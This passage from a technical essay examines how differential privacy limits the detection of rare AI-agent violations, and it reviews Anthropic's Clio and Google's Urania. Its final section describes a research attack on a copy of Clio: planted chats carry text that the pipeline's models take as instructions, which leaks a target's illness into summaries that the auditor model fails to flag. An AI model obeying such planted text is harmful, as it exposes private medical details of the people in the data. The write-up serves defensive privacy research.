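| One in 100 | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% | 99.99% |
| Even odds | 73% | 99.3% | 99.995% | practically 100% |

At epsilon 13.8, the lowest value at which the auditor can reach even odds about a one-in-a-million transfer, a nosy employer who thought there was a 1-in-1,000 chance that Ms. Ruiz had paid a clinic during a session could become 99.9% sure of it. These are upper limits, and most outputs would reveal much less, but the guarantee provides no protection beyond them. Under the same guarantee at epsilon 10, the user who faced a 1% chance that her bank would turn her down could have that chance rise above 99.99%.

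The subtraction attack on Ms. Ruiz shows that such limits matter in practice. Suppose she had one session with a clinic payment, and the firm adds noise to both totals. If each total has an epsilon of 10, the difference between them rounds to the correct number about 98% of the time, compared with about 24% if each has an epsilon of 1.

Cyffers makes the best argument on the other side, using the example of randomized response with 3,790 emojis to choose from. An epsilon of 1.1 gives a true answer 75% of the time when there are two options, but with 3,790 emojis the reported one is wrong 99.92% of the time. Getting a true answer 75% of the time with that many emojis requires an epsilon of about 9.3. So an epsilon that looks far too high for a yes-or-no question still makes one report in four false when there are thousands of possible answers.

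Her example fits the odds form. Each emoji starts with a chance of about one in 3,790, and even a very large factor raises that only to three in four. This protection depends on the attacker starting with no idea which emoji was chosen. An attacker who had already narrowed the choice to two emojis and then saw one of them reported could be more than 99.99% sure. "Did any violation occur?" has only two possible answers from the start, so at an epsilon of 9.3 the firm could answer it truthfully more than 99.99% of the time.

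NIST's publications differ on large epsilons. On its blog, NIST described epsilons below 5 as conservative, said that values from 5 to 20 also provide robust protection in a variety of settings, and allowed that values above 20 might still be meaningful. The draft version of the guidelines by Near and Darais is more cautious. It lists large epsilons as a privacy hazard, while accepting that they may protect people in some cases. Damien Desfontaines's blog post *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?* concedes that values above 5 do not look good on a graph of what an attacker can learn. At epsilon 7, an attacker's suspicion could rise from 1% to 92%.

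The practical case for large epsilons rests largely on real attackers knowing less than the worst case assumes. This is plausible for a broad set of statistics, but an auditor working from the same statistics knows just as little. To make the violation visible, the firm would have to release a statistic aimed at it, for instance by using an epsilon of 10 for the count of violations and keeping all its other answers at a total of 1. The auditor would still not know which session to look at. Such a release could be sensible, but most of the remaining privacy would come from asking only one narrow question at high accuracy, and the firm would do better to say openly that it publishes a nearly exact violation count.

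### What official guidance says about outliers

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, advises in *Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs)* (2023) that differential privacy can be useful for statistics and broad trends, "rather than for detecting anomalies or detailed patterns within data." The guidance does not derive this advice, but the bounds above explain why it is sound when the anomaly is a single record.

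The ICO says that suppressing outliers or adding differential privacy to synthetic data (artificial data that imitates the patterns of a real dataset) can protect the people behind unusual records but makes the data less useful. It warns that an organization sometimes cannot find an acceptable balance, such as when fraud detection needs to capture outliers. In another example, a hospital cannot use a technique that makes patients harder to identify when it has to treat them, but it can use one when it shares regional COVID-19 trends with researchers. Like the hospital treating its patients, an auditor who needs to trace one transfer cannot use a technique that hides individual records.

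In an introductory post, NIST asks how to let people learn the population of Vermont without letting them learn how many people named Joe Near live there. Both are counts, but the second reveals whether one particular person is in the data. When at most one session contains an unauthorized transfer, a count of such sessions is much closer to the count of people named Joe Near.

According to Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a vendor's summary, the final guidelines also warn that epsilons above 10 may not meaningfully protect people, especially outliers. This warning is about privacy, while the ICO's advice is about an analyst's ability to find unusual people. Together they make a large epsilon look worse, because the people with the most unusual sessions may be the first to lose their protection.

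Desfontaines, an independent expert, writes that looking for people whose mortgages are far above the average in their area conflicts with the basic goal of differential privacy, which is to hide information about everyone, including outliers. He says such a task might need another approach. Cyffers, another independent expert, argues that no privacy framework is likely to give meaningful protection when the aim is to detect particular users, because the analyst wants to predict exactly what the guarantee is supposed to hide. She says that using differential privacy anyway would be "privacy-washing."

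Her argument applies only partly to agent logs. The auditor wants to know what the agent did, while the guarantee is mainly meant to protect the user, the plumber and the customer firm. These aims conflict because the same session record contains both the agent's action and these people's private information, and a guarantee for whole sessions hides both.

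## Noisy totals, alarms and statistics about extreme values

Differential privacy hides one violating session because that session changes a count by no more than the noise typically does. If more sessions contain violations, the count rises while the noise stays the same size, so an auditor can detect violations when there are enough of them. Each session still keeps its full protection. The number of violations needed depends on what the firm publishes.

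### How many violations an alarm needs

Suppose the payments firm publishes a Laplace count of the September sessions with an unauthorized transfer, and the auditor raises an alarm if the count exceeds a limit t. On a clean log the published count is pure noise, and it exceeds t with probability ½·e^(−εt). For a false alarm rate of 1%, t must be ln(50)/ε, or about 3.9/ε.

If the log contains k violations, the auditor misses them when the noise pulls the figure down by more than k − t, which happens with probability ½·e^(−ε(k−t)). For a miss rate of 1%, k must lie another 3.9/ε above the limit. The number of violations needed is therefore

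k = 2·ln(50)/ε ≈ 7.8/ε

This is 8 violations at epsilon 1 and about 78 at epsilon 0.1. With the limit at 3.9 and epsilon at 1, the chance of an alarm rises as follows:

| Sessions with a violation | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 54% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 6 | 94% |
| 8 | 99.2% |

No better alarm could manage with fewer than eight violations. Each additional violation can multiply the chance of an alarm by at most e^ε, and can divide the chance of no alarm by at most the same factor. If the chance of an alarm starts at 1% and ε is 1, these two limits cap it at 97.7% after seven violations and 99.2% after eight.

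The formula does not depend on the size of the log. Eight violations are as detectable among a million sessions as among a thousand, so a bigger log lets the auditor detect a lower rate of violations. If violations occur once a month, the firm could detect them by publishing a single count for eight months together. But the alarm would then come most of a year after the first transfer, and the count would use up those sessions' whole privacy budget if the total epsilon is 1. Lowering the false alarm rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 raises the number of violations needed at epsilon 1 only from 8 to 13.

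### Daily reports

If an auditor doesn't want to wait until the end of the month and the privacy unit is a session, the firm can publish a count every day at the full epsilon of 1, because each session falls on only one day. However, if each of thirty daily counts has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 26% of clean months will have at least one. To keep the chance at 1% for the whole month, the auditor must raise the daily limit from 3.9 to 7.3, and it then takes 12 violations on the same day to set off the alarm reliably.

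Daily counts are worse at detecting violations that are spread out. Eight violations on eight different days would set off a daily alarm in only about 1.5% of months, whereas a single monthly count would reveal them 99% of the time. Adding up the thirty daily counts is less accurate than a single monthly count because the sum contains thirty draws of noise, and an alarm based on it needs about 36 violations. The firm would do better to split its privacy budget, with epsilon 0.5 for the daily counts and 0.5 for a separate monthly count. The auditor could then detect 23 violations on one day or 16 in the month.

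Detection gets much harder when the privacy unit is a user. A user who runs one session every day appears in all thirty daily counts, so each count can have an epsilon of only 1/30 to keep the total at 1. With a false alarm rate of 1% for the month, the auditor needs about 337 violations on a single day.

The firm can avoid most of this loss by limiting what each user adds to the counts. For example, it could count each user only once in the month, on the first day one of their sessions contains a violation. Removing a user then changes one daily count by one, and the number needed falls back to 12 affected users on one day. However, the firm has to remember whom it has already counted, and repeated violations against the same user no longer add up. *Edit-Neighboring Data Streams and Privacy under Continual Observation* (2026) notes that restrictions on how users take part have become common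 because they give better accuracy than scaling up the protection to all of a user's entries.

### Paying only for alarms

Daily reports spend privacy budget on every count, including all the uneventful ones. The sparse vector technique, which dates from 2009, spends it mainly on alarms. Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, break it into four steps:

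1. Draw noise once, add it to the limit, and keep the noisy limit secret.
2. For each question, draw fresh noise and add it to the exact count.
3. Compare the two, and publish only "above" or "below".
4. Stop after a fixed number of "above" answers.

Any number of "below" answers uses no more of the privacy budget than one. Suppose two neighboring logs differ by at most one in every count. If the second log's counts are higher, raising the noisy limit by one offsets all the increases at once. The second log with the higher limit is then at least as likely to produce an unbroken run of "below" answers as the first log with the original limit. Laplace noise makes the higher limit almost as likely as the original one, within a factor set by the epsilon allocated to the limit, and this factor applies only once to the whole run, regardless of its length.

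The same argument doesn't cover "above" answers, because the limit would have to move down for those and it can't move both ways at once. The noise on the individual counts has to protect them instead. Each "above" answer uses up some of the privacy budget, so the procedure needs a cap on the number of alarms.

Lyu and colleagues compare six versions of the sparse vector technique and find that four do not give the privacy their designers claimed. One of these publishes the noisy count that it compares with the threshold. Two have no cap on alarms. The fourth adds too little noise, so that with ten alarms the true epsilon is about 15 times the stated one. Chen and Machanavajjhala had already argued, in *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique* (2015), that versions that use no privacy budget for each alarm do not satisfy differential privacy for any finite epsilon,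 but Lyu and colleagues found a mistake in their proof. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) has since provided a machine-checked proof of the technique's privacy for the case where no question depends on earlier answers. An auditor whose log holder relies on this technique should ask which version it runs.

The sparse vector technique helps greatly when there are many questions. Suppose the firm checks the September log against 1,000 rules, and one session might break any number of them. If the firm divides an epsilon of 1 evenly among the rules and the auditor wants at most a 1% chance of any false alarm, about 14,700 sessions would have to break the same rule before the auditor could detect it reliably. If the firm uses the sparse vector technique and allows only one alarm, about 35 sessions are enough.

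That figure assumes Laplace noise and relies on the fact that an additional session can never lower these counts. *Unbounded Differentially Private Quantile and Maximum Estimation* (Durfee, 2023) shows that exponential noise, which is always positive and varies less, gives the same guarantee, which reduces the number from 35 to about 30. For a user who appears every day, one alarm over thirty daily counts with exponential noise needs about 23 violations on a day, compared with 337 when the firm publishes every count.

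The budget is used up after the alarm. *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* (2020) describes the usual remedy of restarting the procedure after each alarm and adding up the privacy losses. If the firm wants to allow ten alarms within a total epsilon of 1, each run gets 0.1, and about 295 sessions must break the same rule. If the firm accepts a small delta, this requirement grows only roughly with the square root of the number of alarms. The auditor also can't learn from an "above" answer how far the count exceeds the limit, and publishing an estimate with fresh noise uses more of the budget.

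Lyu and colleagues recommend a different tool, the exponential mechanism, when all the questions are fixed in advance. It picks one question at random, and a question's chance of being picked grows exponentially with its count. The firm could use half its epsilon to pick the most frequently broken of the 1,000 rules and the other half to get a noisy count for that rule. About 23 violations would then be enough.

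Neither tool lets the auditor find a single violator by testing smaller and smaller groups of sessions, because every group that contains the violator still has a count of one. Such a search needs a privacy guarantee that exempts violators.

### Running totals

The auditor might prefer a total that the firm updates continuously. Researchers call this continual counting. In the standard version, each time step contains either one event or none, and the firm publishes the running total after every step. If each of the million September sessions is one step, the number of sessions is public, and the guarantee covers what happened in any one session.

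Adding fresh noise to every total works badly, because a violation in the first session affects a million totals. At epsilon 1, the noise in each total would have a standard deviation of 1.4 million. The firm could instead add noise to each session's zero or one and then sum the results. The standard deviation at the end of the month would then be about 1,400.

The binary tree mechanism does much better. *Concurrent Shuffle Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation* (2023) explains its structure. With eight sessions, the firm keeps a noisy count for each session, each pair, each block of four, and all eight. The total after seven sessions is the count for the first block of four, plus the next pair, plus the seventh session, so it contains three draws of noise. Each session appears in four counts. With a million sessions, each appears in 21 counts, and no total needs more than 20 counts.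 The standard deviation of the noise in any total is at most about 133.

The tree belongs to a wider family of methods that combine noisy partial sums, as *A Smooth Binary Mechanism for Efficient Private Continual Observation* (2023) describes. For years nobody knew whether any other method could do fundamentally better. *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen, 2026) proved that none can when delta is zero. Over n steps, the largest error must grow at least as fast as (log n)²/ε, and the tree matches this up to a constant factor. The best earlier result had only shown growth of log n/ε. The proof holds even if the firm knows the whole month in advance, so the difficulty comes from publishing all the totals, and publishing them late would not help.

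Harrison and Leeman (2026) obtained the same bound at about the same time in *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting*, building on an earlier manuscript by Bairaktari and colleagues. They also extended it to average squared error and to other values of delta. A delta of 1/n or less does not improve the growth rate. For a log of a million sessions, delta must be below 1/n anyway, so the firm cannot avoid the bound by relaxing the guarantee slightly.

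These proofs concern the worst possible log. Bairaktari and colleagues summarize earlier work on logs with few violations, which found that when the number of events is small compared with log n, the unavoidable error is about as large as the number of events. This error is smaller than in the worst case, but that doesn't help the auditor, because a firm could achieve it by publishing zero after every session.

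The sparse vector technique is the better choice if the auditor only needs an alarm. A single sparse vector alarm with exponential noise needs about 44 violations when the firm checks it after each of the million sessions. An alarm based on the tree's total needs about 620 at the moments when the tree's noise is greatest.

### The largest transfer

An unauthorized transfer may be unusually large, so the auditor might ask for the largest amount any agent sent. Suppose the payment tool permits transfers of up to $1 million, and the largest in September was $48,000. One additional session could raise that figure to $1 million. The noise must therefore be on the scale of the $1 million limit, however small the actual transfers are, and at epsilon 1 the published figure would be useless. Capping transfers at $5,000, as for a noisy sum, would reduce the noise in proportion, but a $900,000 theft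 would then count as $5,000.

High quantiles are much easier to publish. The 99th percentile is the amount that 99% of payments stay below. With 412,306 payments, about 4,100 are larger. A new $1 million transfer adds one payment to that group and moves the percentile by at most about one place in the ranking, which may be a few cents. A new $50,000 transfer would have the same effect if it also lay above the percentile. The quantile is stable because it does not depend on how extreme any one record is, and for the same reason it cannot reveal a single extreme transfer. It could reveal a change that affects thousands of payments, such as a faulty instruction that makes agents pay every large invoice twice.

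Durfee computes quantiles by testing a series of guesses. The firm starts from a low amount such as $1, raises the guess by a small percentage each time, and counts the payments below it. The sparse vector technique stops the search when the noisy count passes the target. In steps of 1%, about 1,400 guesses cover the range up to $1 million, but the whole search uses only one alarm's worth of the privacy budget. At epsilon 1, the search usually stops within a few dozen places of the right rank.

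The standard alternative applies the exponential mechanism to a range of amounts that the firm sets beforehand. If the firm sets the upper end far too high, the range includes a huge number of amounts above the largest payment, and the mechanism may pick one of them. Durfee's method needs no upper end. In his experiments, it did significantly better on the highest quantiles, while the standard method was consistently better on the middle quantiles of artificial data. He mainly uses high quantiles to choose a cap for noisy sums, since a cap that is too high adds too much noise and one that is too low cuts off too much of the real total.

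His method can also estimate the maximum, but an error of a few dozen places matters a lot at the top of the ranking. The auditor would learn more from a count, such as the number of sessions that sent more than $100,000. One session changes that count by one, so eight such sessions are enough for a reliable alarm at epsilon 1.

### Smooth sensitivity

For statistics such as the median, the worst case that determines the noise almost never occurs. If half of all payments were $1 and half were $1 million, one more payment could move the median across the whole gap, but no real log looks like this. The local sensitivity is the most that a change to one record can alter the answer for the actual log. Basing the noise on local sensitivity alone instead isn't safe, because two neighboring logs can have very different local sensitivities, and the amount of noise would then reveal which log the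 firm holds.

Smooth sensitivity solves this by also considering other logs, with less weight the further they are from the real one. Okada, Fukuchi and colleagues (2015), in *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers*, give the definition, which comes from earlier work. For a log X it is the largest value, over all possible logs X′, of

LS(X′) · e^(−β·d(X, X′))

Here LS is the local sensitivity, d is the number of records in which the two logs differ, and β is a small number that depends on epsilon and delta. When epsilon is 1 and delta is one in ten million, β is about 0.014.

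Moving the 99th percentile to $1 million would require changing about 4,100 payments. The weight at that distance is practically zero, so this possibility adds almost no noise. Moving the 99.9th percentile that far takes only about 412 changes, where the weight is still 0.3%, which gives a smooth sensitivity of about $3,000. The Gaussian version that Okada and colleagues use multiplies this sensitivity by 29, for a standard deviation of nearly $90,000. A single change can move the maximum to $1 million, so smooth sensitivity offers no real help for that statistic.

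### Counting outliers

Okada and colleagues applied smooth sensitivity to anomalies, meaning records that are unusual only by comparison with others. They define an outlier as a record with fewer than k other records within a distance r of it. They aimed to publish only the number of outliers and the attributes in which they stand out, without identifying the outliers themselves.

Counting these outliers is hard because one record can determine whether many others are outliers. For example, a record may have several tight clusters around it, each containing k records at distance r from the center. Every record in a cluster has k − 1 neighbors in its own cluster, and the central record is its kth. If the central record moves away, all the records in the clusters become outliers. The number of clusters that fit around the center without touching depends on the number of attributes, or dimensions.

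Okada and colleagues show that in d dimensions the sensitivity is at least 2dk + 1, capped at the size of the dataset. Their upper limit is k times the "kissing number" plus one. The kissing number is the most balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping, which is 2 in one dimension and 6 in two. The known upper bounds on this number grow exponentially with the dimension. With k = 3, one record can change the count by 7 in one dimension, 16 in two, and at least 43 in seven.

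In real data, few records are that close to the boundary between normal and outlying, so the smooth sensitivity is much lower. Okada and colleagues tested their method on two datasets, each with 45 normal records and 5 outliers. One was artificial and had two dimensions. The other was a seven-dimensional sample of Adult, a standard dataset for testing classifiers, with records from the rarer class treated as outliers. They varied epsilon from 0.1 to 0.9 and set delta to 0.01.

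Okada and colleagues report noise 10 to 30 times smaller than with the worst-case sensitivity, and call the method practical in this setting. However, the standard deviation fell below 7 only at epsilon 0.7 or higher, and the data contained only five outliers. With a standard deviation of 7, a reliable alarm would need about 33 outliers among the 50 records. Even 33 may be too few, because their noise formula implies a standard deviation of at least 23 at epsilon 0.7, given that the sensitivity is never below 1. A delta of 0.01 is also very loose for 50 records, since it would allow a procedure that publishes one complete record half the time. The computation can take exponential time, and they say that larger datasets need a faster algorithm.

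Their other method looks for the attributes, or combinations of attributes, in which many records are outliers. An auditor of agent logs might learn from it that sessions stand out mainly by time of day. Publishing a noisy count for every combination would use up the privacy budget, so they use the exponential mechanism to pick the combinations with the most outliers. They tested it on three datasets of between 235 and 500 records, each with 10 outliers, at epsilons from 0.2 to 3.2. Picking more attributes made the choices less precise, and the method performed poorly when no attribute had clearly more outliers than the rest. They suggest that an epsilon between 0.8 and 1.6 might be acceptable because protecting privacy and finding outliers conflict so strongly.

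Counting violations of a stated rule avoids most of these problems. Whether an agent sent an unauthorized transfer depends only on its own session, so one session changes the count by at most one, regardless of how many attributes the log records. With epsilon at 0.7 and delta at zero, a Laplace count of such violations has a standard deviation of 2. If the firm can turn a vague idea of unusual behavior into a rule that a program can check in each session, it will need far fewer cases for a reliable alarm at the same epsilon.

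### Explaining an outlier that is already known

Sometimes the auditor already knows which session is suspicious, perhaps from a customer's complaint, and wants to know what makes it unusual. A transfer of $3,000 may be ordinary among all payments but unusual among first payments to plumbers. Shafieinejad, Kerschbaum and Ilyas (2021), in *PCOR*, call such a comparison group a context and present a method for releasing one. The method protects the other people in the group but not the outlier, because it assumes that the data holder is allowed to name that record.

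Describing the context, or group, in which someone is an outlier can expose the group's other members, even if the description lists no names. In one example, the data holder explains that a lawyer's salary is unusual among chief executives and lawyers in Ottawa's diplomatic district. A reader who knows that only one chief executive lives there may learn that the executive is in the dataset.

The method chooses at random among the valid contexts, meaning those in which the record is an outlier, and favors contexts that cover more people. Checking every context is slow, because just 25 attribute values allow about 34 million combinations. Shafieinejad and colleagues therefore start from one valid context, move to others that differ in a single attribute value, and use the exponential mechanism to decide where to search next. On the salaries of 51,000 public employees in Ontario, this search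 took 37 minutes on average, compared with three days for an exhaustive search. At epsilon 0.2, the chosen context covered on average 90% as many people as the largest valid one.

The guarantee is weaker than ordinary differential privacy. An invalid context can never be the answer, so if a context is valid only because of one person's record, releasing that context reveals that the record is in the data. Shafieinejad and colleagues therefore guarantee protection only between neighboring datasets that have the same valid contexts. In their tests on the salary data, changing one record left the valid contexts the same 99.8% of the time with one outlier detector but only 89% with another.

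They also examined neighboring datasets whose contexts did not match, and found no case that exceeded the limit of e^ε. But they checked only the contexts that were valid in both datasets. The danger is a context that is valid in only one, because the ratio then has no upper limit. A firm that used this method on agent logs would have to consider this risk when choosing its outlier detector, and someone would first have to find the suspicious session by other means.

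## Minimum group sizes in reports on AI use

An alarm on a noisy count works only for a question the log holder fixed in advance, such as how many sessions contained an unauthorized transfer. An auditor may also want a report on whatever the agents did, including behavior nobody thought to list. In such a report, the presence of an entry can expose someone, no matter how noisy its count is.

Log holders usually deal with this through a release threshold, a minimum group size below which they withhold a statistic or summary. (An opening threshold, by contrast, is the number of matches that one account must reach before anyone can read its records.)

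### How high the threshold must be

Suppose the payments firm takes its categories from the September log, and each session falls into exactly one category. The firm counts the sessions in each category that occurs, adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to each count, and publishes only the categories whose noisy count exceeds a threshold T.

The noise protects a session that shares its category with others. If a session is alone in its category, the category can't appear without it, so delta has to cover the chance that it appears, as with a list of flagged sessions. The lone session gives its category a count of 1, and the category appears if the noise exceeds T − 1, which happens with probability ½·e^(−ε(T−1)). Keeping this probability at or below delta requires

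T = 1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε

At epsilon 1 and a delta of one in 100 million, the threshold is about 18.7. If September's unauthorized transfer forms a category of its own, that category has a one in 100 million chance of appearing in a report. This suppression is intentional, because the threshold formula is based on the requirement that a lone session stay hidden.

| Sessions in the category | Chance that the category appears |
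|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001% |
| 8 | 0.001% |
| 16 | 3% |
| 18 | 24% |
| 19 | 62% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 23 | 99.3% |

A category needs 23 sessions to appear reliably in a report, whereas eight violations reliably set off an alarm on a count that the firm chose in advance. The firm can therefore detect unauthorized transfers from fewer cases if it names "unauthorized transfer" as a category beforehand. The threshold most hinders the detection of new kinds of misbehavior, because no category exists for them yet.

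Whether violations appear in the report also depends on how finely the firm divides its categories. If 30 sessions contain an unauthorized transfer and share one category, that category is practically certain to appear. If the firm splits them by type of payee into three categories of ten, the chance that at least one of them will appear is about 0.02%. A firm that wanted to hide violations could choose very narrow categories and still satisfy the definition of differential privacy, so an auditor should have a say in choosing them.

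A larger privacy unit raises the threshold. If the guarantee has to cover users who can each appear in up to 12 categories, and the firm counts each user once per category, the firm needs 12 times as much noise and has to divide delta among the 12 categories. The threshold is then about 244 users.

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses a whole-number version of the same rule. At epsilon 1 and the same delta, this version hides a lone session as well as the earlier one does. Its threshold is 18 and its noise never exceeds 18 in either direction, so any category with at least 37 sessions is certain to appear.

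Many release thresholds involve no noise. The log holder publishes every group with at least, say, 50 members. This stops a casual reader from singling anyone out, but someone who contributes 49 members can tell that a fiftieth exists if the group is published. The noisy threshold limits this attack. If an attacker plants 18 sessions in a category, the category appears 24% of the time without the target's session and 62% of the time with it, so its appearance is only weak evidence that the target's session is there.

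### Clio

Anthropic built Clio to study how people use its Claude models without having staff read the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A small language model summarizes each conversation in a sentence or two and leaves out names and other private details.
2. Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A standard algorithm called k-means groups summaries with similar embeddings into clusters.
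3. Clio discards clusters that fall below a minimum number of conversations or a minimum number of accounts. The second minimum prevents one busy user from filling a cluster alone.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. A model acting as an auditor reads the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

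Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start from a few dozen broad topics and work down to thousands of narrow ones. Anthropic doesn't disclose the exact number of clusters, because abusers could use it to work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice.

Clio has no formal privacy guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues say that differential privacy is difficult to apply to a system that produces rich text, and they rely on several layers of protection and on tests. In a test on 5,000 conversations, a language model found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the final cluster descriptions. The model had agreed with the correct label in 98% of 1,237 test cases, but the researchers had inserted the private details in those cases, and no attacker was trying to get past the checks.

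Clio's output gives a good picture of common use. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right one of 20 broad categories. It assigned 84% correctly in a similar set of conversations about harmful topics.

### What Anthropic changes when it looks for violations

Anthropic also uses Clio to find users who break its rules. For this, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy audit, and staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorized people can see these results.

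Most of the violations that Clio found this way were patterns across conversations. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke a rule, but together they showed a network of automated accounts, which Anthropic removed. In another case, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to produce sexually explicit role-play. Clio groups conversations by meaning, so it caught some attempts that a search for identical text would have missed.

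The use of Clio closest to analyzing agent logs came in October 2024, when Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. The company ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude had operated a computer, to look for problems its tests had not anticipated. Tamkin and colleagues say this helped the safety team refine its measures and act against some accounts, but describe the outcome only in general terms.

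The Clio paper also says that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behavior is absent. Removing the privacy thresholds would not fix this, because summarizing a cluster also hides rare events. The model that names a cluster sees a random sample of 50 of its summaries and is instructed to choose a name that fits most of them, not just one or two. In a cluster of 100 conversations, a single unauthorized transfer has a 50% chance of being in the sample, and even then the name should leave it out.

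However, Clio can improve the tools that examine conversations one at a time. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score how concerning each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average score with how often Anthropic's classifiers had flagged its conversations. The classifiers had flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. They had also wrongly flagged job applications and questions about combat statistics for *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters. Anthropic could use these findings to correct its classifiers, which could then catch a violation that occurs in only one conversation.

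Reports of this kind have since become more common. According to *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), Clio is now called Anthropic Insights, and in August 2026 Anthropic presented a pilot in which outside researchers used it to run studies. Anthropic published the cluster summaries from the pilot. OpenAI uses classifiers with fixed lists of labels and publishes only results that combine 100 users, while Google's and Microsoft's systems remove personal details and then summarize. *CLIOPATRA* classes the privacy protections of all four companies' systems as heuristic. These systems are meant to describe how people use AI assistants, which is much easier than reporting every violation by an agent.

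### Urania

Liu and colleagues at Google designed Urania to work like Clio while satisfying differential privacy. Like Clio, it first creates a summary and an embedding for each conversation. It then uses a differentially private version of k-means to find noisy cluster centers, and assigns each conversation to the nearest center. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold.

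For each remaining cluster, Urania takes a sample of conversations, and a language model chooses up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. A language model then writes the cluster's summary from the keywords with the highest noisy counts, without seeing any conversation. Under the post-processing rule, this last step doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, even if the model ignores instructions to leave out names.

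Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. Anthropic has not published Clio's code, so they compared Urania's summaries with those of a simplified copy that they wrote themselves. They set epsilon to 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for building the keyword list, and varied the rest:

| Epsilon for clustering | Epsilon for keyword counts | Total epsilon | Topics that Urania kept |
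|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

With no noise, Urania kept 91% of the topics, so most of the loss comes from the privacy protection. The strictest setting loses more than nine topics in ten, even though its total epsilon of 5 is well above the 1 that Near and Darais associate with strong protection. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to about 300 over the same range, largely because the private clustering put many centers where there were no conversations. Liu and colleagues suspect that certain kinds of conversation drop out systematically, but their tests can't identify which kinds, and an auditor would particularly want to know that.

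A language model that compared pairs of summaries preferred Urania's to the simplified Clio's 62% to 70% of the time, but when it scored them separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. Liu and colleagues' examples suggest that the model preferred broader summaries. For a conversation in which someone asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio gave "Russian Language Support and Communication" and Urania gave "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology."

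A fixed keyword list also makes new behavior hard to detect. Some versions of Urania build the list from the private conversations and include only keywords that pass a release threshold. With up to five keywords per conversation, an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in 100 million, the paper's formula gives a threshold of 89 conversations. A word for a new form of misbehavior would need to appear in about 90 conversations to have an even chance of being added to the list. The firm could add "unauthorized transfer" by hand, but the noise would still hide a single occurrence.

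Urania's guarantee covers a single conversation, and Liu and colleagues leave a guarantee covering all of a user's conversations to future work. They also tried to measure leakage directly, in 200 runs on sets of 100 artificial conversations. In half of the runs, one conversation was about a sensitive medical matter. A simple detector scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With so few runs, chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so the test provides little evidence about either system.

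### An attack on Clio

Annamalai and colleagues made a much more serious attempt to extract private information. They built a local copy of Clio rather than attacking Anthropic's live system. They added one artificial chat, in which a person describes symptoms and a past illness, to 1,000 real chats from a public dataset. The attacker knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the illness. The researchers repeated this for 100 targets.

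The attacker submits chats that resemble the target's and also contain text that the language models in the pipeline mistake for instructions. The copy of Clio had a minimum cluster size of 50, so the attacker submits 49 chats and uses the threshold to test whether the target's chat is grouped with them. The cluster survives only if the target's chat is included, and the planted instructions then cause the model to include the target's illness in the published summary.

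In one version, the attacker names an illness only after finding a matching summary and otherwise gives no answer. The results depended heavily on which models ran the pipeline:

| Models used in the pipeline | Targets for which the attacker gave an answer | Share of answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

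Someone who guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone was right for 22% of all targets. The paper's headline figure of "up to 65%" is for Qwen, but the figure is 17% for Claude, the model Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for. Even 17% is a serious failure, because these people's illnesses appeared in a summary that was supposed to contain nothing private.

Larger datasets made the attack harder because the planted chats were less likely to end up in the same cluster as the target. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of targets exposed fell from 26% among 1,000 chats to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Precision was perfect at the largest size, but if there were again 100 targets, that result is based on two answers. Anthropic's published analysis of general use covered a million conversations, ten times as many as the largest test.

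Across the four model families, the attacker extracted the illness from 163 cluster summaries. The automated privacy auditor flagged none of them and gave more than half the best possible privacy rating. In its explanations, the auditor noted that the summaries contained no names or places, and it treated age, gender and symptoms as general information. Together, however, these details were enough for an attacker who already knew some of them to extract the illness.

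The attack also works only if the attacker can submit dozens of chats (from several accounts if the system also sets a minimum number of accounts), and if both these chats and the target's end up in the sample that the company analyzes. An attacker who doesn't know the minimum group size can submit 1,000 chats, but the model that writes the summary would then receive the target's chat only about 5% of the time. The targets in the tests were artificial, for ethical reasons.

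Annamalai and colleagues write that when they reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, questioned how feasible the attack was, and said it was exploring remedies including better filtering and restricted access. An outside audit during the August pilot could not reidentify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider that a researcher, or someone a researcher knows, could plant conversations before a study. This objection seems fair, because the pilot gives more people a reason to try the attack and advance knowledge of what a study will examine.

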